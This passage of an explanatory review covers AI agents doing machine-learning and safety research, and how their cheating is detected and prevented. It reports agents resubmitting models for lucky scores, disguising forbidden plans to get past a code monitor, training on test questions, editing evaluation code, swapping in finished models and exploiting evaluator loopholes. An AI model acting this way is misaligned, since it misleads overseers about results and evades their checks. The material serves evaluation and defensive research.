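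The researchers also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. It used the same audit to guide its search, so the 65% may be somewhat inflated.

### Thirty-nine cases in 1,601 transcripts

Chen and colleagues then searched the transcripts for cheating. Claude Sonnet 5 read each transcript in pieces and rated how suspicious each piece was from 1 to 5. If any piece scored 4 or more, Claude Opus 4.8 read the whole transcript to check for cheating. The researchers found cheating or attempted cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%.

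In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format while trying to avoid detection, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the code check. Some cases involved more than one of these behaviors. Only one case, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

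The 2.4% is the rate of cheating per attempt at a method. Each of the ten projects involved 44 to 221 attempts, with an average of about 160. If cheating were equally likely in every attempt, a project of average size would include about four cases, and only about one such project in fifty would have none. Anyone who delegates a whole project to such agents should therefore expect some cheating.

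The true rate could be higher, because nobody measured what share of cases the monitor caught. If it caught half, the rate would be nearly 5%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, since Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such intentions in its recorded reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

That argument does not cover accidental faults, because there is no intention behind them to find. For example, 88% of the proposed methods used a ready-made public dataset. If one of those datasets contained benchmark questions, the code and the agent's reasoning might not show it.

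Anthropic's models also did the research, approved the code, looked for cheating, and staged and scored the audits. The models may share blind spots, and Anthropic has an interest in the results. However, it published its code and enough detail for outsiders to see the drop in instruction following.

### Does a benchmark make the work safer to automate?

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to hand over to agents because each fix is tested on an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. They present it as an exception to the argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute.

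Bowkis and colleagues discuss research meant to show that a future AI system is safe. Developers can't test this directly by deploying the system where it could do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what those results imply about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise task because it has no clear criterion of success and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. Agents could therefore produce a convincing but false assurance of safety without intending to deceive.

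People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that would not occur to a person. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, revealing to the model that it is being tested, which could change its behavior.

Combining many studies can also mislead people if the studies share a wrong assumption. Suppose each of ten studies has a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that it is wrong in a way that hides the danger from every study, the chance that all ten miss the danger is at least 5%. Agents built on the same model are likely to share such assumptions.

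Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they do not measure how often it does. They accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Wen and colleagues point out that agents also have an advantage over people because they record every failed attempt by default, while human researchers usually publish only what worked.

A benchmark removes some of the difficulty, because two people who disagree about a method can run the same test and get similar scores. But people still have to choose the benchmarks, decide how large a loss of ability is acceptable and judge what a higher score means for a model in use. The instruction-following result shows how such a choice can go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about work that looks clear-cut. Automated safety testing, for example, involves many small decisions about what to look for and how to present the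 findings.

In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues no longer call the benchmark objective. They say only that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, decide whether a fix works. This narrower claim is easier to defend because some of the benchmarks use a language model as the judge. It also makes clear that the safety of the arrangement depends on whoever chooses the benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over choosing them too, and any flaw in a benchmark would then affect all the research that optimises it.

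### Cheating on PostTrainBench

Outside researchers have also recorded what agents do on PostTrainBench, the model-training test that Prasad and colleagues used for their pilot runs. An agent gets a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and has ten hours on one GPU to raise the model's score. The agent has internet access and can use any training method. PostTrainBench uses four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools, creative writing and health advice.

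In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) forbade agents to train on test questions, change the evaluation code or use a different model. In early trials, one agent had altered the evaluation code to inflate its score, and another had downloaded a finished model instead of training the one it was given. The researchers then rewrote the instructions and added a language model to look for cheating.

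In a later round of evaluations, that judge flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. The most common violation was loading the test set and training on it. One agent trained on 448 science questions ten times and wrote in a code comment that this was to "overfit". Others copied test questions into their scripts and called them synthetic examples. Claude Opus 4.6 copied functions and changed only their names, by adding a suffix.

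Some cases were less blatant. Claude Opus 4.6 identified by number the test questions its model got wrong, then wrote training examples to fix those failures. Developers routinely study errors this way, but they are supposed to use validation data. The same agent trained on a public dataset that included problems derived from a programming benchmark, a leak that is hard to see in the code. Earlier, GPT-5.1 Codex Max had often trained on test data from a tool-use benchmark, but it may have done so by mistake because the publishers had labelled the file "train".

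The judge also found one substituted model. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted a finished model from the same family and admitted it in a code comment. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data, but did so hours later. The researchers think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

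When the judge flags a run, the agent gets the base model's score instead. Suppose the base model scores 13% on a programming benchmark, an honest run would score 25%, and a run trained on the test questions would score 80%. An agent that always cheats will still average more than an honest one unless the judge catches at least $(80-25)/(80-13)\approx 82\%$ of its runs. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can miss cheating and flag honest runs, but they do not measure how often.

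Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 23.2%, and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for that is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as well, at 21.6%, and had no flags.

Even the scores from agents that followed the rules may be slightly high. The agents could run the evaluation themselves, and in one published example an agent tested its model on 150 of the benchmark's problems between rounds of training. The rules allowed this, but an agent that keeps the version with the best result is using the test to choose its model, which can inflate the final score.

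The rates for Claude Opus 4.6, 14% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic put at 2.4%, don't show that the newer model cheats less, because the tests differed. A PostTrainBench run lasts up to ten hours and can include many attempts, while each of Anthropic's transcripts covers one. Anthropic's agents also knew that a monitor would read their code before it ran.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

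All of these projects gave the agents a score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied research without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 to answer each one and write its own paper. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Because the originals were not yet public, the agent could not look up the findings.

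The agent completed all the engineering without help, but the two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The graders found its choices of data and experiments unprincipled and said its conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agent had tested its ideas on small datasets it had picked by hand or made up, then presented the lack of an effect as a finding.

An experiment that is too small can easily miss a real effect. Suppose one method is right 70% of the time and another 75%, and a researcher tests each on a separate set of 100 cases. The standard error of the difference is about 6.3 points, so a standard significance test would detect the improvement only about 12% of the time. A paper that concludes "no improvement" from a nonsignificant result here makes an error of inference that no evaluation script checks for, even if its code is flawless, its data has no leakage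 and its scores are correct.

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues still consider the papers unambiguously poor. They repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different tools, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work. The researchers plan to test newer models, but expert grading is hard to scale because each review takes days of work by someone who knows the question well.

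In this case, the agent asked AI reviewers for comments over dozens of rounds, and they never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the same problems that the human graders found later, so finding the faults was not the main obstacle. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its existing results instead of running better experiments.

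## Experiments on detection

In these real research runs, nobody measured how many faults the AI reviewers and monitors missed. To measure that, experimenters need work with known faults, which they usually have to plant. They also need sound work to measure false alarms.

### One bad command among 264

HackBench, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether a language model can find reward hacking in a research agent's full trajectory. It contains 169 trajectories from 13 long machine-learning tasks. The agents, built on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, worked by typing commands into a terminal. The commands in each trajectory are numbered. The model under test, called the monitor, reads the whole trajectory and returns the numbers of the commands that make up the hack.

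In 41 of the trajectories, the agents hacked on their own. Agents rarely did this when the instructions forbade it, and their hacks were of only a few kinds, so Li and colleagues also inserted hacks into 128 honest runs. In each, GLM-5.2 wrote commands for one of eight kinds of hack, such as adding test data to the training set or leaving bad results out of an average, and then changed the later terminal output to match. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked each edited run, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed.

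The median trajectory is more than a million characters long and has 264 commands, one of which is a hacking command. A few runs have many more hacking commands, up to 383.

Li and colleagues score a monitor by its recall and its *precision*, the share of the commands it names that really are part of the hack. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, the two combine into a single score called F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

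If one command is at fault and the monitor flags it along with one other command, the monitor's recall is 100%, its precision is 50% and its F1 is 67%. If it flags only the other command, all three are zero. The table gives each monitor's average over the 169 trajectories.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
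| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Claude Opus 5's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall because it named too many commands in some runs and too few in others. Still, 65% is far better than guessing, since a random pick from the median trajectory would be right once in 264 tries. GLM-5.2 did worst, although it had written most of the hacks.

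The benchmark's hacks may be easier to find than those in an ordinary collection of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol found the candidates for the 41 natural cases, so any hack it overlooked is missing. Any inserted hack that neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 recognised is presumably missing too.

A bigger limitation is that every trajectory in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark gives little information about how often a monitor would flag honest runs. In its follow-up study, Anthropic found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of the other 1,562 would raise about 78 false alarms, twice the number of known cases.

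Huang and colleagues found that reviewers of final submissions catch direct use of test labels more reliably than they catch faults that resemble ordinary research choices.

### When every file agrees

Dong (November 2026) measured false alarms and compared a language model with programs that apply fixed rules. The main auditor was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which checked code written by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

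One experiment used 74 correct solutions to SciCode problems. Dong packaged each solution with a log of its run, a results file and a short report that gave the source of every number. Each package also had a faulty version. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, the results file and the log contradicted one another. In each of the other 25, all three files contained the same wrong value, which was either a thousand times too large or off by 5%.

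A program that traced each reported number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the 25 consistent ones. It checked only whether the files agreed, so it could not detect a wrong number that was the same in every file. The language model read each package four times and flagged 23 of the 25 consistent packages. In 21 cases it gave a sound reason, usually after working out the result from the code by hand. For one package, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000.

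The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages. Dong read these objections one by one and judged that eight correctly described mistakes in how the packages had been put together and four were wrong. Counting all 12 flags as false alarms would have given a false-alarm rate of 16%. Models made the judgement after the fact, since no person rated anything in the study.

A test score affected by leakage resembles the 25 consistent packages. If a leaky script prints an accuracy of 94%, the log, the paper and a second run will all show 94%. Nobody can calculate by hand what accuracy a random forest should reach on a given dataset, so the calculation that exposed the wrong numbers in Dong's packages would seldom help here, and the reader has to find the leak itself.

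### Rules that a program can check

Dong's experiment shows what a language model overlooks when a fault is spread over many rows of data. It used 280 tables of 120 rows from four collections in the physical sciences, each with a card describing the columns and their units. Half of the tables were clean, and each of the others had one of seven faults, such as mixed units, swapped columns or duplicated rows.

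| Checker | Faulty tables flagged, of 140 | Clean tables flagged, of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Program written from the cards | 92 | 0 |
| Language model, four readings | 65 | 4 |
| Either one | 112 | 4 |

The language model found some faults that the program had no rule for. In one table, Dong had converted the average radius of three atoms to a larger unit, so it was given as 1.6 while the radii covered a range of 135 picometres. The model flagged this as impossible. But it flagged none of the 20 tables with a shuffled target column and none of the 20 with duplicated rows, although a program can easily find exact duplicates.

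Fixed rules had a similar advantage in an experiment that tested finished prediction models without reading any code. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model could only submit invented patients and look at the predicted risks. Each of 24 prediction models had a planted flaw, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. The language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. All three misses involved the same flaw, the reversal with the smallest effect. A script found all 24 flaws, but to find the reversals it needed a list of established risk factors and the direction of each one's effect.

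Both experiments favoured the programs because the experimenters knew in advance what kinds of fault to expect, whereas researchers rarely have a complete list of what could go wrong in a project.

### What a warning is worth

Scientific code was harder to audit than reported numbers. Dong had the model read 81 faulty and 150 correct solutions to single steps of SciCode problems, eight times each, without seeing the tests. Dong counted a solution as flagged if, in any of the eight readings, the model found a fault serious enough to block the solution.

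At first the instructions opened with the whole problem, although each program was meant to solve only one step. The model flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. It objected to some correct programs because they did not solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the task so that it named the step to be solved and gave the rest as background. On the same programs, false alarms fell to 36.0% and recall fell to 72.8%. The fall in false alarms is clear, but the fall in recall is less certain because one of two statistical tests could not rule out chance.

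The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common faults are. If 100 of 1,000 code steps are faulty, the auditor, with a recall of 72.8%, flags about 73 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 36.0%, it also flags 324 of the 900 correct steps, so only 18% of its 397 warnings are correct.

| Instructions and readings | Faulty steps flagged, of 100 | Correct steps flagged, of 900 | Share of warnings that are right |
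|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem, eight readings | 88 | 618 | 12% |
| One step, eight readings | 73 | 324 | 18% |
| One step, one reading | 62 | 178 | 26% |

A warning multiplies the odds that a step is faulty by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate. With the rewritten task and eight readings, that ratio is $72.8/36.0\approx 2$, so a warning only doubles the odds, from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9. With one reading, the ratio is about 3. The seven extra readings lower it because they increase false alarms proportionally more than real finds. Of the 603 steps without a warning, 27 (4.5%) are faulty, compared with 10% of all steps before the audit.

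These rates are approximate, because SciCode's flawed tests may have rejected some correct programs.

Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses has no such error rates, because it is exact for any proof the kernel has checked. The ratio is therefore infinite, and a warning is correct even if only one proof in a million has the fault.

Language models do better or worse on other kinds of code than in Dong's SciCode test. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six models as reviewers of short, self-contained functions. If 10% of functions were faulty, 35% or 59% of the rejections would be false alarms, depending on which of two sets of labels is used to judge correctness. If 30% were faulty, the shares would be 12% and 27%. When asked again, the models accepted only 28 of 167 correct programs that they had rejected the first time.

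Dong also used ordinary programming exercises, but kept only faulty programs that had already passed the visible tests. Eight readings caught 30.0% of these and flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Many of the faults may have been impossible to identify from the instructions, because the hidden tests checked behavior that the instructions did not specify. Three sets of auditors missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two models later rated those 57, and for 44 of them both rated the instructions as not settling what the program should do.

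After Dong added one sentence to the auditor's rules, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover, the auditor flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs instead of 10. It probably flagged more correct programs too.

The auditor's developer might also affect the results, since Anthropic's models checked the work of other Anthropic models in the studies of automated safety research. When Claude Haiku 4.5 audited SciCode steps it had written, its recall was 47 points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's. But it also raised fewer false alarms, and the two models differ in ability and in how they were run, so the comparison doesn't show that a model is lenient towards its own work.

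### Models that always find something

Some experiments used planted statistical mistakes instead of programming errors. Chelate and Heuer (2026) gave language models statistical analyses with known flaws. According to Dong, the models almost always found the flaws but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. If one analysis in ten were flawed and the models caught every flaw, 18% to 40% of their warnings would be right.

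A request for criticism can produce criticism regardless of the material. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reviewed short statistical claims for "any statistical issues", and all six criticised every valid claim. Some of these criticisms may have been reasonable, since a claim of a sentence or two always leaves something out. But the fact that a model criticised a claim did not show whether the claim was sound, so the experimenters had to count how often a model named the specific flaw.

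Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, obtained much lower false-alarm rates with whole papers. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and planted 357 errors in copies of them. The errors concerned citations, mathematics, numbers or the general argument. They ranged from subtle, such as a small numerical difference between the abstract and the text, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. Twelve reviewing systems read the faulty copies and a clean copy of each paper.

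On machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the most errors (81.1%). On astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, found the most (70.6%). The choice of model had a large effect. Given a one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two smaller models designed specifically for reviewing found less than 3%.

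Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10% on the clean copies. This rate is per objection and counts only objections that a reviewer stated clearly. Dong counted a whole program as a false alarm if any reading raised a blocking objection, so the two rates are not comparable. At a 5% error rate, a review with twenty objections would contain one false objection on average.

Extra evidence helped the reviewers most when they could not settle the question from the paper alone. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors by reading and 91% when it could also run code. Skepthical, which had to fetch and read the cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 27%. This advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew the cited work.

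All of these errors were visible in the paper or in a source it cited. Many leaks are not visible in either, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to run the code of the civil-war studies.

### Missing information

Reviewers may find omissions harder to notice than mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first version of the test was too easy, so Litvak made it harder by deleting information as well as changing it. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence that explained how the main outcome was calculated.

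GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, at a cost of about 30 cents per paper. Refine.ink, a commercial service that costs about $50 per paper, found 57. The systems found different errors, and together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published only the best.

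If a paper leaves out how many models the researcher tried before choosing one, nothing in the paper looks wrong.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 errors, but nobody checked whether the other comments were right. The planted errors needed several rounds of checking with an AI model, and Litvak did not verify all 100 by hand.

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted flaws in the logic that connects a paper's results to its claims. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews that automatic systems wrote. This test differs from Litvak's because a system could detect a flaw and still write much the same review.

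### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors make recall easy to measure, but they may differ from the errors that researchers make. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) used both kinds in *SciCoQA*. They looked for places where a paper describes one method and its published code implements another. In one example, the code mapped two quantities to the range from 0 to 1, which the paper did not mention.

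The dataset contains 92 real mismatches from 72 papers, found through public bug reports and articles by people who had tried to reproduce the work. It also contains 543 artificial mismatches, which GPT-5 created by changing the code of other projects. Of the 22 models tested, none found more than 46.7% of the real mismatches. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the artificial ones, helped by having created them, but all the models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets. An artificial test can therefore be good for comparing models but exaggerate how much they would catch in practice.

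The most difficult mismatches to find were important steps in the code that the paper left out. A reader can search the code for a step the paper describes, but to find an omission, the reader has to decide which of hundreds of undescribed details should have been in the paper. Most models also did worst on papers from 2025, which they were less likely to have seen in training. When given only the code, the leading models still found about half as many real mismatches as they had with the paper, because the code came with summaries or because the models remembered the paper.

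False alarms were less of a problem than missed mismatches. Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined 224 reported mismatches that were not on their list, from 20 papers in their own field. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 94% of its reports, GPT-5 in 86% and a smaller open model in 67%. After the researchers added the important new finds to the list, the three models had found only 41 to 56% of the expanded list. These figures are probably too high, since the list can't include mismatches that everybody overlooked.

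SciCoQA leaves out ordinary bugs, so it covers only some of the faults that can make a score invalid. A script that leaks test data exactly as its paper describes would count as matching the paper.

Models did much worse in an earlier test. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors had admitted, mostly by publishing a correction and otherwise by retracting the paper. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched one of the 91. In eight attempts at the same papers, the models rarely found the same errors twice.

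The 21.1% is now mainly of historical interest, because much stronger models have come out since. The 6.1% may have been too low from the start. Son and colleagues counted every report not on their list as wrong, but Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that most of the unlisted reports they checked were right. Son and colleagues did have specialists check some of the models' reports, and concluded that a genuine new error was very unlikely. They also saw models make the kind of mistakes students make. False alarms are hard to measure on real papers because no real paper is known to be free of errors.

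### Human auditors

People are an imperfect standard too. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that human auditors with full transcripts barely beat chance at spotting deliberately falsified studies. Accidental faults may be easier to find because nobody tries to hide them, or harder because the researcher doesn't know about them and so can't leave any sign of knowing.

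*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams tried to reproduce published findings in quantitative social science and looked for errors in them. Researchers who worked with an AI assistant did better than teams in which the AI took the lead, but no better than researchers who had no AI.

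## Trials of prevention

People and models both miss faults in finished work, so it helps to rule out some faults before the work begins. Comparator does this for Lean proofs. Its design leaves a dishonest author few ways to influence the result, so it doesn't look for signs of cheating in how the author found a proof. Each of its main parts has a rough counterpart in machine learning.

| Part of comparator | Counterpart for a test score | What remains open |
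|---|---|---|
| Trusted challenge file | A task definition and test set that the agent can't change | Whether the test cases represent the cases of interest |
| Sandbox, with the check outside it | An evaluation script that runs in a separate container or on another machine | How much the agent learns about the answers from its scores |
| List of permitted axioms | A list of permitted data and models | What the permitted data and models contain |
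| Several kernels | Independently written versions of the metric | Mistakes in the definition that all the versions share |

Reading a theorem doesn't make a false proof of it valid, so a challenge file can be public and anyone can check it for mistakes. A test set is useless once the agent can read the answers, but keeping it private also prevents most of the people who might find its mistakes from seeing it.

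Technical barriers matter because instructions alone do little. BAITBENCH's rule against shortcuts lowered the rate of reward hacking by only six points. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none passed verification. The false claims stopped only when the system itself required verification.

### Locking the script and the data

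In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how well two of these barriers work, separately and together. They used three ordinary tasks: predicting credit risk from a table, classifying CIFAR-10 images, and deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agent received a workspace with a training script, an evaluation script and the data, and could propose changes to any file. The experimenters then ran the code, logged the files it opened and compared the reported score with a reference score.

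The trial compared four levels of protection. With no protection, the agent's version of the evaluation script produced the score, and the training code could read the test data. With the script locked, the score came from a clean copy of the script outside the workspace. With the test data blocked, the training code got an error if it tried to open the test files. The fourth level combined both protections.

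In every run, a scripted attacker tried to falsify the score and read the test data. Two ordinary agents were told only to improve the metric. The table shows how often each fault succeeded. The rates were the same for both language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion).

| Protection | Scripted attacker falsifies the score | Scripted attacker leaks test data | Ordinary agents, either fault |
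|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Script locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each barrier stopped one kind of fault and had no effect on the other. Anyone who tested only the ordinary agents would have concluded that locking the script was enough, because those agents never tried to read the test data.

That last result is weak evidence about current agents, since both models are small and old, and stronger agents have trained on test questions in PostTrainBench. The 50% is also hard to interpret because each ordinary agent produced half of the runs, so the rate would be the same if one always changed the evaluation script and the other never did. The zeros in the bottom row show that the barriers stopped one fixed attack, but a more inventive attacker might get through. Atinafu and Cohen note that their log can miss files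 that the code opens through a separate program.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control agent that changed nothing, and their detectors never flagged it for cheating. In 11 of its 240 unprotected runs, the reported score differed from the reference score without any tampering. They labelled these runs inconclusive, so a score difference alone did not count as cheating.

Locking the script made the ordinary agents' runs 25 to 31% longer, partly because the agents triggered more evaluations and checks. At that pace, they would complete 20 to 24% fewer experiments in the same amount of time. Using both barriers made the control agent's runs only about 2% longer. The relative slowdown would probably be smaller in research where each model takes days to train.

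### What gets past a separate evaluator

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, studied isolation on a larger scale. They collected 419 exploits from public agent runs on 178 tasks and determined which exploits each of six common security measures would have blocked. Running the evaluator in a separate environment was the most effective measure, protecting 82 to 95% of the vulnerable tasks for each of four kinds of fault, including reading hidden files and changing trusted ones. Hiding the evaluator's files until grading was enough to achieve most of the protection against reading them.

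These figures are probably too optimistic, because an agent can look for another loophole when one is closed. None of the six measures helped against evaluators that give a pass when something goes wrong, or against tests that measure the wrong thing.

In one task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean. The evaluator ran separately and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the agent's files contained a setting that switches off the kernel check, so an invalid proof got full marks. Comparator would have caught the invalid proof because it exports the proof and runs the kernels outside the sandbox. The Lean Language Reference gives this setting as an example of dishonest code.

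Comparator can do this because an exported proof is inert data. A trained model is harder to make safe. Zheng and colleagues found evaluators that loaded an agent's file with `pickle`, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the file. Submitting a list of predictions instead avoids this, but an agent can change one prediction at a time and watch the score, as some did in the study by Wen and colleagues. An evaluator could also accept only the model's numerical parameters and load them into its own code. This approach would avoid both problems but limit the agent to designs that the evaluator supports.

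Other systems restore their scoring files before each check. *MELD* (2026), in which several agents do research together, does this and also keeps test labels in a private directory. CAISI reports that five models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but that the edits never worked because the scorer restored the files before grading. In five tasks, however, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the restored tests without properly fixing the bug, for example by disabling a check that the code was failing.

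### Lists of permitted data

A trained model doesn't come with a list of the data it depends on, as a Lean proof does with axioms, so the organisers have to control the data while the agent works. They can supply approved files, block internet access and log which files the training code opens. Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets rely on researchers to declare what they used, which doesn't help if they don't know about a leak.

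One case collected by Zheng and colleagues shows why control during the run matters. An agent had to work out which records in a telecoms dataset referred to the same entity. It found the task's public source files, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Another agent solved the task honestly, and both got full marks. A grader who saw only the answer files would have had no reason to treat the two agents differently.

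Blocking the internet would have stopped the download, but it also stops agents from installing software and reading documentation, so the organisers have to install everything in advance. Even an approved file can contain test questions, as in PostTrainBench, where a dataset's publishers had labelled test data "train". An approved language model may have memorised the benchmark. Somebody has to examine each approved file and model, whereas Lean's three standard axioms are the same for every theorem.

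### Several versions of a metric

If one kernel accepts a proof and another finds an error in it, at least one of them has a bug, but two correct programs that compute a metric can disagree because they follow different conventions. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives an example using the precision–recall curve, which shows how a model's precision changes as it flags more cases. Two methods of calculating the area under the curve gave 0.230 and 0.412 for the same predictions. The model had produced only seven distinct scores, so the result depended heavily on how each method filled in the curve between them. With continuous scores, the two methods gave 0.354 and 0.353.

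Such differences also occur between programming languages. *Machine Learning Evaluation Metric Discrepancies across Programming Languages and Their Components* (2024) found that libraries calculated accuracy the same way but differed on another common metric, the Matthews correlation coefficient, when there were more than two classes. The organisers therefore have to specify how a metric is calculated before they can use a second implementation of it to find bugs.

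AI agents have made it easy to write extra versions of a program, but the versions often share mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 versions that passed a first test, and ran them on a million random cases. At least two versions failed on 429 of the cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

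Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed less than once in a million cases. Extra versions therefore catch many coding mistakes but miss many misreadings of the specification. They can't catch leakage either, because every correct version of a metric would produce the same inflated score.

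### What no lock can guarantee

Comparator also relies on people to state the theorem correctly, but a theorem covers every case in its statement, while a test set is only a sample. Suppose an agent trains a model on X-rays from one hospital and scores 92% on a fully protected test set from the same hospital. The model may do worse at other hospitals, where patients may have different diseases and the X-ray machines may differ. Only somebody who knows where doctors will use the model can judge whether the test cases are suitable.

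The locks also do not protect the test set before the run starts. The agent's language model may already have learned the answers from its training corpus, which would inflate the score. Comparator does not have this problem, because a memorised proof is still valid.

### Scoring once and scoring less often

An evaluator can also limit what an agent learns from its scores. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), an agent uses validation scores to improve another AI agent, then chooses one final version. A separate grading service evaluates this version once on the test tasks and returns no feedback, so the agent can't tune its work to the test score.

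Test data that is used only once can't contribute to the research, and a single score may be unlucky. Choosing the best result across agents can also bias the score. Suppose 50 agents each submit one model to the same 1,000 test cases, and every model has a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors are independent, the best score will average about 87.5%. A company that publishes only this score will overstate the model's accuracy, even though each agent used the test once.

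*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this problem on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the top score by about 50 points. On Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead over another is expected to beat it 57% of the time.

Where agents need feedback, the organisers can limit the number of scores, but a tight limit makes small improvements slow to measure. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a competition to build coding agents in which each team may submit once a day. The public score is the number of tasks solved out of 58, and one submission's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. To measure an improvement of one task with a standard error of half a task, a team would have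 to submit the old and new versions 18 times each, which takes 36 days. Teams can run the scorer on their own computers, but a local setup can differ from the official one without any error message.

*RSIGym* (2026), an environment for research agents, instead counts each evaluation against a fixed budget that also covers training. This discourages needless requests, but each score still reveals as much information as before. The reusable holdout and Blum and Hardt's Ladder reduce that information, but they give vaguer feedback and require more test data.

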